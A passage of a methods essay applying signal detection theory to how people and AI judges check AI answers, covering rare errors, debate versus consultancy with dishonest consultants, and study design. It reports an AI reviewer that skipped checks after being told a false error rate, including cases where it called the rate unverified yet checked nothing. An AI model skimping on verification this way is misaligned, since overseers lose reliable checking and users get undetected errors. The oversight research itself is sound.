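The best c also depends on sensitivity. If a new format raised the judge's d′ from 1 to 2, with 10% wrong answers and equal costs, the best c would rise from −2.20 to −1.10. The judge would still be using the same likelihood-ratio cutoff to accept answers, although a researcher might mistake the change in c for a shift toward skepticism.

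The earlier judge finds a definite flaw in half of the wrong answers and never in a right one, so an answer with no visible flaw has a likelihood ratio of 2. The judge should accept every such answer if the best β is below 2 and reject every one if it is above 2. Rejecting only some of them out of general caution is never the best policy.

### Rare targets in visual search

Most psychological research on how people respond to rare errors uses visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Passing a bag that contains a weapon corresponds to accepting a wrong answer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

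When targets are rare, people miss more of them, mainly because their criterion shifts. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations toward saying that nothing was there, while sensitivity changed by 0.13, which could easily be chance. The true criterion shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

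Feedback after every trial increased the shift by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people sometimes shift the other way. When they sort single items into categories and one category becomes rare, they start to include borderline items in it. Caruso and colleagues report that this reversal has not appeared reliably in visual search, where removing feedback mostly weakens the usual shift.

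When targets are rarer, the best threshold for reporting one is stricter, so missing more of them isn't necessarily a mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that lets us compare people's thresholds with the best ones. In its contests, 290 people looked for cancerous "blast" cells in images of white blood cells. A third of the images came with feedback, and prizes depended on performance on those. Among the remaining images, 20% showed blasts in every condition.

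When 20% of the feedback images also showed blasts, people missed around 35–40% of blasts and raised false alarms on around 10–15% of other cells. The midpoints of these ranges give a d′ of about 1.5 and a lean of about 0.4 toward "no blast". A lean of about 0.9 would have given the highest accuracy, so people had moved in the right direction but less than halfway.

When half of the feedback images showed blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the share of blasts among the other images was the same. Epping and colleagues present this as a remedy for bias, but in the version where people answered yes or no, the contest ranked them by accuracy on the feedback images, so the new mix also changed which threshold would rank highest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of what people expected to see from the effect of what the prizes rewarded.

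Other remedies for missed targets also tend to work by moving the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with occasional trials that contained known targets and gave feedback. These trials reduced misses without changing the criterion, apparently by directing attention to the features of the planted targets. The benefit was largely limited to those targets, so planting one kind of error among AI answers might not help people notice another.

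### Rare errors in AI output

Errors become rarer as AI systems improve, which may make the remaining ones harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can therefore cost more to check than less accurate output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

There is less direct evidence from people checking AI output than from visual search. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, for a d′ of 1.13 and a c of −0.72. With that mix and that d′, this criterion would be optimal if accepting a wrong rating were about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If it is five times as harmful, the experts were far too trusting. However,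 the experts rated their agreement on a scale, and the researchers decided which scores counted as catching an error, so the measured criterion partly reflects the researchers' choice.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that points in the opposite direction from visual search. It studied systems that decide easy cases themselves and pass hard ones to a person. Such a system can give the person a very different mix of cases from the one in the world. In a set of chest X-rays, three methods that passed on about 10% of all images passed on 38–48% of the rare-class images.

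The researchers then had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. When one class was far more common, people were less accurate on that class, whichever it was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgment when the same answer kept coming up, as students do when the correct answer on a multiple-choice test is "B" five times in a row. If the same happens with AI answers, people who expect many errors and find few may start to reject correct answers. The explanation comes from exploratory analyses, and the participants classified images themselves rather than judging an AI's answers.

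### Stated error rates

Telling people how accurate an AI is can move their criterion. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 participants whether two photographs showed the same person, with an AI's prediction on screen. The researchers described the AI as 95% accurate in one block and 70% accurate in another, though it was about 93% accurate in both.

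For a typical participant and pair of faces, the paper's regression implies these rates:

| Stated accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 27% | 2.25 | −0.52 |
| 70% | 94% | 21% | 2.37 | −0.37 |

The lower figure made people accept fewer correct and fewer wrong predictions, with little change in d′. Each block of 48 pairs contained only three or four wrong predictions, so the rates for wrong predictions are imprecise.

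A stated error rate can also change how much a judge checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model, reviewed short financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and it could look up each figure in the company's filings. It was told to count each look-up as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes. The 27 minutes needed to check all nine figures were therefore worthwhile only if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error.

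When told the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked every figure. Lijo then gave it 40 briefs, 12 of which contained an error, but stated an error rate of 3% instead of 30%. The reviewer made about seven fewer look-ups per brief and missed 9 of the 12 errors, whereas it missed none when told the true rate.

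The reviewer missed errors because it had stopped looking, not because it had become more tolerant of the errors it saw. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. But because it checked less, its verdicts contained less information about which briefs were right. The formula for the best c assumes a fixed amount of evidence, but judges also decide how much evidence to gather. Trust that leads them to read less can lower d′ as well as c.

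### What a half-wrong test set can miss

A study in which half of the answers are wrong may therefore be a poor guide to both how judges behave in use and their pooled accuracy there. Forecasts usually apply the study's two error rates to the new mix of correct and incorrect answers, which assumes that the criterion stays the same.

Suppose a judge with d′ = 1 has a c of 0 in the study and so accepts 31% of wrong answers. If 10% of answers are wrong in use, the forecast is 69% accuracy and 31 false acceptances per 1,000 answers. But if the judge gets used to seeing right answers and moves to c = −1, accuracy will be 87%, with 69 false acceptances per 1,000. The forecast was too low for accuracy and less than half the true figure for false acceptances.

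The direction of the error is hard to predict. In everyday use, people seldom learn at once whether an answer they accepted was wrong, so laboratory results with feedback after every trial may exaggerate the drift toward trust. Without feedback, a judge might not drift, or might become more suspicious. A study that pays the same bonus for every correct verdict, as Palod and colleagues did, makes both errors equally costly and, with half of the answers wrong, rewards a c of 0. A doctor checking an AI's diagnosis faces a different proportion of wrong answers, and the two errors are not equally harmful.

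The effect of a format could also depend on the share of answers that are wrong. If highlights make people more trusting when half the answers are wrong, they may have less effect on people who already accept nearly everything, or they may make them accept even more. We can't distinguish these possibilities from a study that tests only one share of wrong answers.

### A lopsided training set that taught discrimination

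Training on mostly one kind of example doesn't always make people favor that answer. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated images from photographs. The lesson showed 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could easily have taught the analysts to say "AI" more often. Earlier lessons had done something similar. One raised accuracy on AI-made faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

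The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 afterwards, about half of them real each time. The lesson mainly improved their discrimination. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion moved by 0.12 toward saying "AI", which could easily be chance.

The paper's best-known figures, a gain of 9 points in overall accuracy and 14 points on real images, are less reliable. Half of the analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the others saw the sets in the opposite order. Each published gain is how much more one group improved than the other. If set A is easier, the group that saw it second will improve more even if the lesson teaches nothing.

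Averaging the two groups removes this problem. The paper's regression coefficients then give the following accuracies:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 64% | 67% |
| AI-generated images | 77.5% | 85.5% |

These figures imply that d′ rose by 0.38 and the criterion shifted by 0.11 toward "AI", almost the same as the paper's own signal detection results. They show more improvement on AI images than on real ones, contrary to the paper's claim, but they still support the conclusion that the analysts' discrimination improved. If the analysts had only become readier to say "AI", accuracy on real images would have fallen to about 52%.

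The lesson may have avoided a larger shift because its real images had ordinary flaws, such as compression blur, which the instructor used to show that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. The analysts also listened to explanations rather than making hundreds of judgments with feedback, so the experiment doesn't contradict the findings on rare targets. No group took both tests without the lesson, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers didn't test whether the gain lasted.

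### Taking advice as a detection problem

In many workplaces, people form their own view and then decide whether to change it on an AI's advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets on this decision, with over 41,000 choices by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They looked at cases where a person first disagreed with the AI, and counted adopting the AI's decision as accepting it and keeping one's own as rejecting it.

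When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected its incorrect advice 80% of the time. They leaned strongly toward rejection, although the AI was right in about 62% of these cases.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI decide independently and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's decision, breaks any tie. In the table, a tiebreaker who sides with the AI counts as accepting its decision.

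| How the disagreement ends | Correct AI decisions accepted | Incorrect AI decisions accepted | d′ | c | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person considers the AI's advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 52% |
| A second person breaks the tie | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 | 62% |
| The AI always wins | 100% | 100% | 0 | – | 62% |

Tiebreakers were more accurate overall than advice-takers in all ten datasets. Berger and colleagues attribute this partly to people being poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and partly to their being reluctant to take advice. On these averages, reluctance accounts for nearly all of the difference, because d′ is almost the same for both groups. Advice-takers with the same d′ and the best criterion, about −1.1, would have been right 63% of the time.

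These averages combine tasks with different results. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time, so accepting more of its advice would have been enough to close the gap. On book reviews, people and the AI were both accurate and the criterion was already close to neutral, so people could have matched the tiebreaker only by discriminating much better between correct and incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues examined explanations of the AI's decisions in 16 further conditions and found no consistent effect on discrimination or the criterion.

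When a person already disagrees with an AI, the best criterion for accepting its answer depends on how often the AI is wrong in such disagreements. If the two are equally accurate and make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, the AI is wrong in half of their disagreements, even if both are right 95% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the best criterion is then c = 0. The AI's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how readily the person should give way.

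### Does a pure shift count as a benefit?

A format that only moves the criterion can still reduce losses substantially. Suppose the earlier judge, with d′ = 1 and 10% wrong answers, loses 9 units for each false acceptance and 1 for each false rejection. The expected loss per 1,000 answers is 682 units at c = −1 and 555 at c = 0. To achieve the same reduction with the criterion still at c = −1, a format would have to raise d′ from 1 to about 1.6, which is more than most of the formats in the studies above achieved.

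People also don't reliably find the best criterion on their own, as the cell labellers and advice-takers show, and instructions don't always move them to it. When Cai and colleagues told AI judges to be conservative, one model rejected far more wrong answers and another hardly changed. Lijo told the reviewer to treat the stated error rate as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the figure unverified and checked nothing. A format that reliably moves the criterion could be useful where instructions fail.

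One argument against crediting the format with the shift is that a simpler change may produce the same one. Kokje and colleagues produced it by changing one number on the screen, and Epping and colleagues by changing the mix of feedback images. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. Rewards can also help, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. Even a warning may have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, although noticing errors is not the same as rejecting more answers.

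A criterion shift caused by the format is also harder to adjust when the costs change. An employer can rewrite an instruction for each use, but a redesigned display affects every answer in the same way. Moving the same judge from c = −1 to c = 0 saves money when false acceptances cost nine times as much as false rejections. When both errors cost the same, the move raises the total cost, because errors increase from 129 to 309 per 1,000 answers. Better discrimination, by contrast, lowers the total cost whatever the mix of correct and incorrect answers and whatever each error costs, provided the judge sets the criterion well.

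We think a pure shift in the criterion should count as a benefit only for a particular use, where the mix of correct and incorrect answers and the harm from each kind of error are known. The format must also do better than the easiest other way of producing the shift. Even then, the shift shouldn't count as evidence that answers have become easier to check. Highlighted reasoning doesn't meet these conditions for a benefit when both kinds of error are equally harmful. If 13% of answers were wrong and the students' error rates held, highlights would raise accuracy from 78% to 81%, but accepting every answer unread would give 87%.

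## Designing and analysing a study that separates the two

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model over several rounds to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. At each stage of training, the researchers selected at most one right and one wrong solution per problem. They dropped problems where the model's solutions were all right or all wrong, and gave 75 people balanced sets drawn from every stage. Participants had 45 seconds per solution, were told to make their best guess if time ran out, and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. They gave 15,983 verdicts in total.

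People judged the solutions more accurately and faster as this training went on. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Half of the solutions were wrong at every stage, so a changing share of wrong answers can't explain either result.

### What mean accuracy can show

The paper's charts show mean accuracy, not separate figures for right and wrong solutions. With equal numbers of both, mean accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, which still depends on the criterion. A judge with a d′ of 1.5 who accepts 50% of right solutions and 7% of wrong ones scores 72%. If that judge becomes less skeptical and moves to c = 0 with the same d′, the score rises to 77%. Solutions that are hard to read in 45 seconds could well make people skeptical, so part of the improvement may come from a change in the criterion.

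Mean accuracy does set a minimum for sensitivity. In the equal-variance model, balanced accuracy at a given d′ is highest when c = 0, so

d′ ≥ 2 × z(balanced accuracy).

A balanced accuracy of 75% implies a d′ of at least 1.35. But two stages of training can have the same minimum d′ and different actual sensitivities, so the charts can't show how much sensitivity changed. Someone could measure the change by sorting the verdicts by whether the solution was right.

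The exclusions also affect the comparison. At each stage, the researchers excluded about a third of the problems because the model's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect. The remaining problems changed as the model improved, so people judged somewhat different problems at each stage. The researchers also removed four people whose accuracy was no better than chance. Anyone who accepts every solution in a balanced set scores 50%, so this rule can remove people who are extremely trusting as well as people who can't tell right from wrong.

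The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw solutions from each round of training in order, over about a month. People caught fewer of the misleading solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue may have affected it. Also, nearly all of these solutions were wrong, so accuracy on them measures little besides the false acceptance rate. The later solutions may have been subtler, or people may have become more trusting over the month. Mixing in correct solutions and showing all the rounds in random order would separate these explanations.

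### Accepting, rating and choosing

Judges can accept or reject a single answer, rate their confidence in it, or choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Percentages correct from accept-or-reject studies and two-way choice studies aren't comparable, because judges with the same d′ score higher when they choose between two answers.

In a two-way choice, the judge picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and, because both impressions vary, a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. So the judge is correct with probability Φ(d′ ÷ √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve below x. An unbiased judge who accepts or rejects single answers is correct with probability Φ(d′ ÷ 2).

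| Percentage correct | d′ if judges accept or reject (c = 0) | d′ if judges choose between two |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 69% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 76% | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 84% | 1.99 | 1.41 |

A two-way choice between a correct and an incorrect answer measures sensitivity separately from trust or skepticism, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. It therefore can't detect whether a format makes judges more trusting. If people will see one answer at a time in practice, researchers need an accept-or-reject study, preferably with confidence ratings, which also let them plot an ROC curve. In a two-way choice, researchers should randomise the order of the answers, because judges may favour the one shown first.

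The same distinction applies to AI judges. Kirchner and colleagues trained their small checking model on pairs, rewarding it for scoring a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same problem. Adding 10 to every score for one problem would leave that reward unchanged, so training on pairs alone gives no fixed threshold for accepting a solution. They added a penalty that pulls scores toward zero, which mostly prevents such shifts, but whether zero is a good threshold still depends on the mix of training solutions.

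Such a model can rank solutions well but still be poor at accepting or rejecting them. Suppose its scores have a d′ of 2 within each problem, but the average score varies between problems with a standard deviation of 1. With one threshold for all problems, d′ falls to 2 ÷ √2, or 1.41. Researchers should therefore set and test the threshold on single answers to new problems.

### Debate and consultancy

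Research on AI debate usually compares it with "consultancy", in which one expert argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about stories that only the experts could read. In both arrangements, judges saw two possible answers and gave a probability for each. Consultants argued for the right answer half the time. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, the figures were 78% and 80%.

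The percentages are comparable in that all judges faced two answers. But in consultancy only one answer has an advocate, so the judge in effect accepts or rejects the consultant's answer. The accuracies for honest and dishonest consultants are then enough to calculate d′ and c. The 88% in the table follows from the overall accuracy if half of the human consultants were honest.

| Consultant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
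|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |

Michael and colleagues attribute the better results with GPT-4 partly to its being a poor liar. But judges also believed it less often when it was honest. The criterion differs between the two kinds of consultant by about three standard errors, so judges were clearly more skeptical of GPT-4. The difference in d′ is less than one standard error, so there is no good evidence that they could more easily tell GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones.

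Human debate's lead over human consultancy depends on how often consultants argue for the wrong answer. Judges accepted most of what consultants told them, so they would have been right more often if more consultants had been honest. If judges still accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates, consultancy would match debate's 84% accuracy once about 86% of consultants argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues split consultants evenly between right and wrong answers to make consultancy comparable with debate, and they acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half of the time.

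It is also unclear how much of debate's lead comes from the experts rebutting each other. If a judge saw two opposing consultants, each providing independent evidence with a d′ of 1.43, and picked the better case, the judge would be right Φ(1.43 ÷ √2), or 84%, of the time, the same as in the debates. Debates were about a third shorter than single consultancies, so rebuttal may have made up for having less text. With GPT-4, the same calculation predicts 89%, far above the actual 78%, so it should not be given too much weight.

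In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges stated a confidence between 5% and 95% and were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. An accuracy of 78% implies a d′ of at least 1.54, so a judge who heard two independent consultants would be right at least 86% of the time. That is close to the 88% for debate, although each debater had only half as many words as a consultant.

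A better baseline would show the judge both cases without any rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this "double consultancy", and uses the difference between it and debate to measure what refutation adds. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it was the strongest baseline in that work. A related baseline averages a judge's verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. This should also cancel much of the effect of the judge's trust in consultants, since each answer benefits from that trust once.

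Khan and colleagues also found that selecting consultants' most persuasive arguments made AI judges less accurate, because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Judges becoming more willing to accept answers could produce this pattern with no loss of sensitivity. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If every argument becomes more convincing by 0.4 standard deviations, the rates rise to 95% and 56%. Acceptance rises by 16 points for wrong answers and only 5 for right ones, partly because the judge already accepted most right answers, and accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

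Researchers sometimes let the AI choose which answer to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), AI judges agreed with the AI's choice less often in debate than in consultancy. Either skepticism or better discrimination could reduce agreement, so researchers should report agreement separately for correct and incorrect choices.

More recently, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. If so, accuracy after debate was only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing and 1.2 above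 accuracy after consultancy. The debate group also started well below 50%, and people who guess again will on average move back toward 50%. The rise is encouraging, but the study is too small to show that debate beats consultancy.

### Standard errors and sample size

If H is the acceptance rate for right answers and F the rate for wrong ones, the standard error of d′ is approximately the square root of

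H(1 − H) ÷ [n_R × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [n_W × φ(z(F))²],

where n_R and n_W are the numbers of right and wrong answers judged, and φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x. For a judge with d′ = 1 and c = 0, each part equals 1.72 divided by the number of judgments. With 100 judgments of each kind, the standard error is 0.19.

If d′ is estimated equally precisely for two formats, the standard error of the difference is √2 times the standard error for either format. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a difference of 0.3 in d′ therefore requires about 600 judgments of correct answers and 600 of incorrect answers per format. The table assumes that d′ is near 1, the criterion is near neutral, and all judgments are independent.

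| Size of difference | Judgments of each kind per format, to detect it in d′ | Judgments of each kind per format, to detect it in c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,350 | 340 |
| 0.3 | 600 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 220 | 55 |

A difference of 0.3 in d′ would raise an unbiased judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. Detecting it takes more judgments if the criterion is far from neutral, about 950 at c = 1 instead of 600. If Kirchner and colleagues' verdicts were spread evenly over ten sources of solutions, each source would have about 800 of each kind, enough for a useful comparison of d′.

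Judgments by the same person aren't independent, which increases these numbers. Suppose each judge sees ten right and ten wrong answers in one format, and judges' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting a difference of 0.3 then takes 104 judges per format, instead of the 60 needed if true d′ didn't vary. If each judge saw 100 answers instead of 20, the study would need 56 judges per format but 5,600 verdicts instead of 2,080, so recruiting more judges is usually a better use of money than having each one judge more answers.

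Showing every judge both formats, on different questions, removes much of this variation because it compares each judge with themselves. However, seeing one format may change how people read the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each person a single debate. They calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people to detect a "medium" effect. For a right-or-wrong outcome near 50%, a medium effect between two equal groups is a difference of about 25 percentage points, far larger than most formats are likely to produce.

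### Why averages distort d′

Pooling the verdicts of trusting and skeptical judges lowers d′, as in the earlier example with thresholds at −1 and +1. Pooling across questions can also lower it, because both the right and the wrong answer look convincing for some questions and doubtful for others. If this variation between questions has a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1 falls to 0.71 in the pooled verdicts.

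Averaging the judges' individual d′ values creates a different problem when each judge sees few answers. With four right and four wrong answers per judge, as in the study by Palod and colleagues, the log-linear correction limits d′ to 2.56, even for a perfect judge. Judges with a true d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion would average 1.66. If a format made them more skeptical, raising c to 1, their average would fall to 1.21 even though their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had not changed.

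*The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* uses simulations to show that two-step analysis distorts both d′ and the criterion and produces too many false findings when researchers compare conditions. A mixed-effects model, which analyses all the verdicts together, kept false findings near the intended rate and was better at detecting real differences.

### One regression for both changes

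A probit regression predicts the z value of the probability that a judge accepts an answer:

z(probability of accepting) = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × format + b₃ × correctness × format.

Here correctness is +½ for a right answer and −½ for a wrong one, and format is 0 for the original format and 1 for the new one. In the original format, the last two terms vanish and the equation becomes d′ × correctness − c, which gives the two formulas that define d′ and c. Applied to the invented judge, whose acceptance rates went from 90% and 30% to 80% and 15%, the regression gives these values:

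| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | −c in the original format | 0.38 |
| b₁ | d′ in the original format | 1.81 |
| b₂ | Change in c, with the sign reversed | −0.48 |
| b₃ | Change in d′ | 0.07 |

The product term, b₃, is the change in sensitivity. Software often codes wrong answers as 0 and right ones as 1, and then b₂ no longer gives the criterion shift. It gives only the format's effect on the z value for wrong answers. This effect is −0.51 for the invented judge. The criterion shift is then −(b₂ + b₃ ÷ 2), which is still 0.48.

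Published descriptions of the intercept can be confusing. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* calls it the criterion, which is true only with the ±½ coding and a reversed sign. *Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making* uses the same kind of regression with 0 and 1 coding.

A mixed model includes terms that let judges differ in criterion and sensitivity, and let questions differ in how convincing their answers look. It should also let the format's effect vary between judges if they see both formats, and between questions if the same questions appear in both. Without these terms, the analysis treats 20 verdicts from one person as if they came from 20 people.

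Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how the model handles judges with few verdicts. It estimates each judge's values partly from that judge's verdicts and partly from everyone else's, so a judge who makes no errors doesn't need a correction. They provide code for an example in which people from three training groups each judge 40 videos. The model's d′ describes a typical judge and question, so it is usually higher than a d′ from pooled verdicts and shouldn't be compared with it. The basic model still assumes that judges' impressions of right answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones.

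*How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 32,776 judgments from 14 lie-detection experiments and found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. The theory predicts this when there are equal numbers of truths and lies and the criteria are fairly similar. But the same paper found that different analyses of the same data could give inconsistent results. A format that shifts the criterion also breaks the conditions under which accuracy is a good substitute for d′.

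### Timeouts, "unsure" and scarce right answers

When a judge runs out of time without giving a verdict, researchers have to decide how to count the answer. Kirchner and colleagues asked for a guess, while the study of highlighted reasoning recorded a rejection. Outside AI research, *Visual perceptual learning is effective in the illusory far* counted a missing response as "absent".

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones when there is enough time, but runs out of time on a fifth of each. Counting timeouts as rejections lowers the acceptance rates to 64% and 16%, so d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.35 and c rises from 0 to 0.32. If the judge instead guesses at random when time runs out, d′ falls to 1.29 and c stays at 0. Excluding the timeouts would restore the original rates here, but in practice people run out of time on harder answers, so excluding those trials makes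 the task look easier than it is.

Researchers should record timeouts as a separate outcome, count them by format and correctness, and check whether the conclusion holds under each way of handling them. If unread answers would be rejected in actual use, researchers should count timeouts as rejections when predicting performance there, but not when measuring discrimination.

If a study offers an "unsure" option, dropping those responses can inflate d′. Take a judge with d′ = 1 who accepts above a threshold of +0.5, rejects below −0.5, and is unsure in between. Counting "unsure" as either a rejection or an acceptance gives the correct d′ of 1, although the criterion differs. Dropping the unsure responses raises d′ to 1.41, because it removes the hardest third of the answers. A format that only made people say "unsure" more often would then appear to improve their discrimination.

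An ordinal probit model avoids this by estimating one d′ and a separate threshold for each boundary between responses. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used it for 200 students who rated their spellings as certainly correct, rather certain or uncertain. The same model can treat "accept", "unsure" and "reject" as three ordered responses.

If each judge sees only one right answer, as in the nine-to-one design of Zhou and colleagues, that judge's false rejection rate can only be 0 or 100%. Adding wrong answers doesn't help much. With 90% wrong answers, a study needs about 3,300 judgments per format to match the precision of 1,200 judgments split equally between right and wrong answers. If the intended use has few right answers, researchers can compare formats using an equal mix, then run a smaller test at the realistic mix to see whether the criterion moves.

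The same judge also shouldn't assess the right and wrong answers to a question at separate times, because they would then judge the second by comparing it with the first. Michael and colleagues allowed each judge only one question per story for a similar reason. Choosing at random whether to show the right or wrong answer to each question prevents judges from working out the last few verdicts by counting.

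### A group told only to be more careful

A study of a new format should include a group of judges who see the original format and are told to accept an answer only when they are confident in it. Comparing this group with the one that sees the new format shows what the new format adds beyond a request for caution. The group also provides a second point on the original format's ROC curve.

That second point can show how much the new format adds, which the bell curves can't settle. In the new format, the invented judge accepted 15% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. If the careful group also accepts 15% of wrong answers and 78% of right ones, the new format has added almost nothing. If the careful group accepts 15% of wrong answers but only 45% of right ones, as a judge who looks for definite flaws might, the new format is much better. This comparison doesn't assume any particular shape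 for the curves.

The careful group will rarely have exactly the same false acceptance rate as the group using the format being tested. When the rates differ, researchers can draw a straight line on the ROC graph between the points for the original group and the careful group. They could reach any point on that line by giving the careful instruction for some answers and not others, so a format above the line does better than such a mixture. But the true curve may bow above the line, so a format only slightly above it may have changed only the criterion.

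An instruction may also have no effect on people's judgments. In *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, forewarning people did not significantly affect how accurately they judged liars or truth-tellers. That study predicted whether each verdict was correct, not whether the person believed the speaker, so the terms have the opposite roles from those in a model that predicts belief. A warning that improved discrimination would raise accuracy overall, so it would appear in the main effect of warning. A shift toward skepticism would raise accuracy on lies and lower it on truths, so it would appear in the product of warning and truthfulness.

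If a pilot shows that the instruction has no effect, a larger penalty for accepting wrong answers may work better. The careful group may also spend longer reading and get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A new format would then have to produce a larger improvement than that, so researchers should record how long each group takes.

### What to report

- The numbers of right and wrong answers accepted and rejected in each format, so that readers can calculate any other measure.
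- d′, c and the change in each, with confidence intervals and the method for handling rates of 0 and 100%.
- The numbers of judges and questions, and how many answers of each kind each judge saw.
- The exact question, response options, time limit and payment, and what judges knew about the share of wrong answers.
- Timeouts, "unsure" responses and exclusions, by format and correctness.
- The results of the group told to be more careful.
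- Expected pooled accuracy at the share of wrong answers in the intended use.
- The individual verdicts, with anonymous labels for judges and questions.
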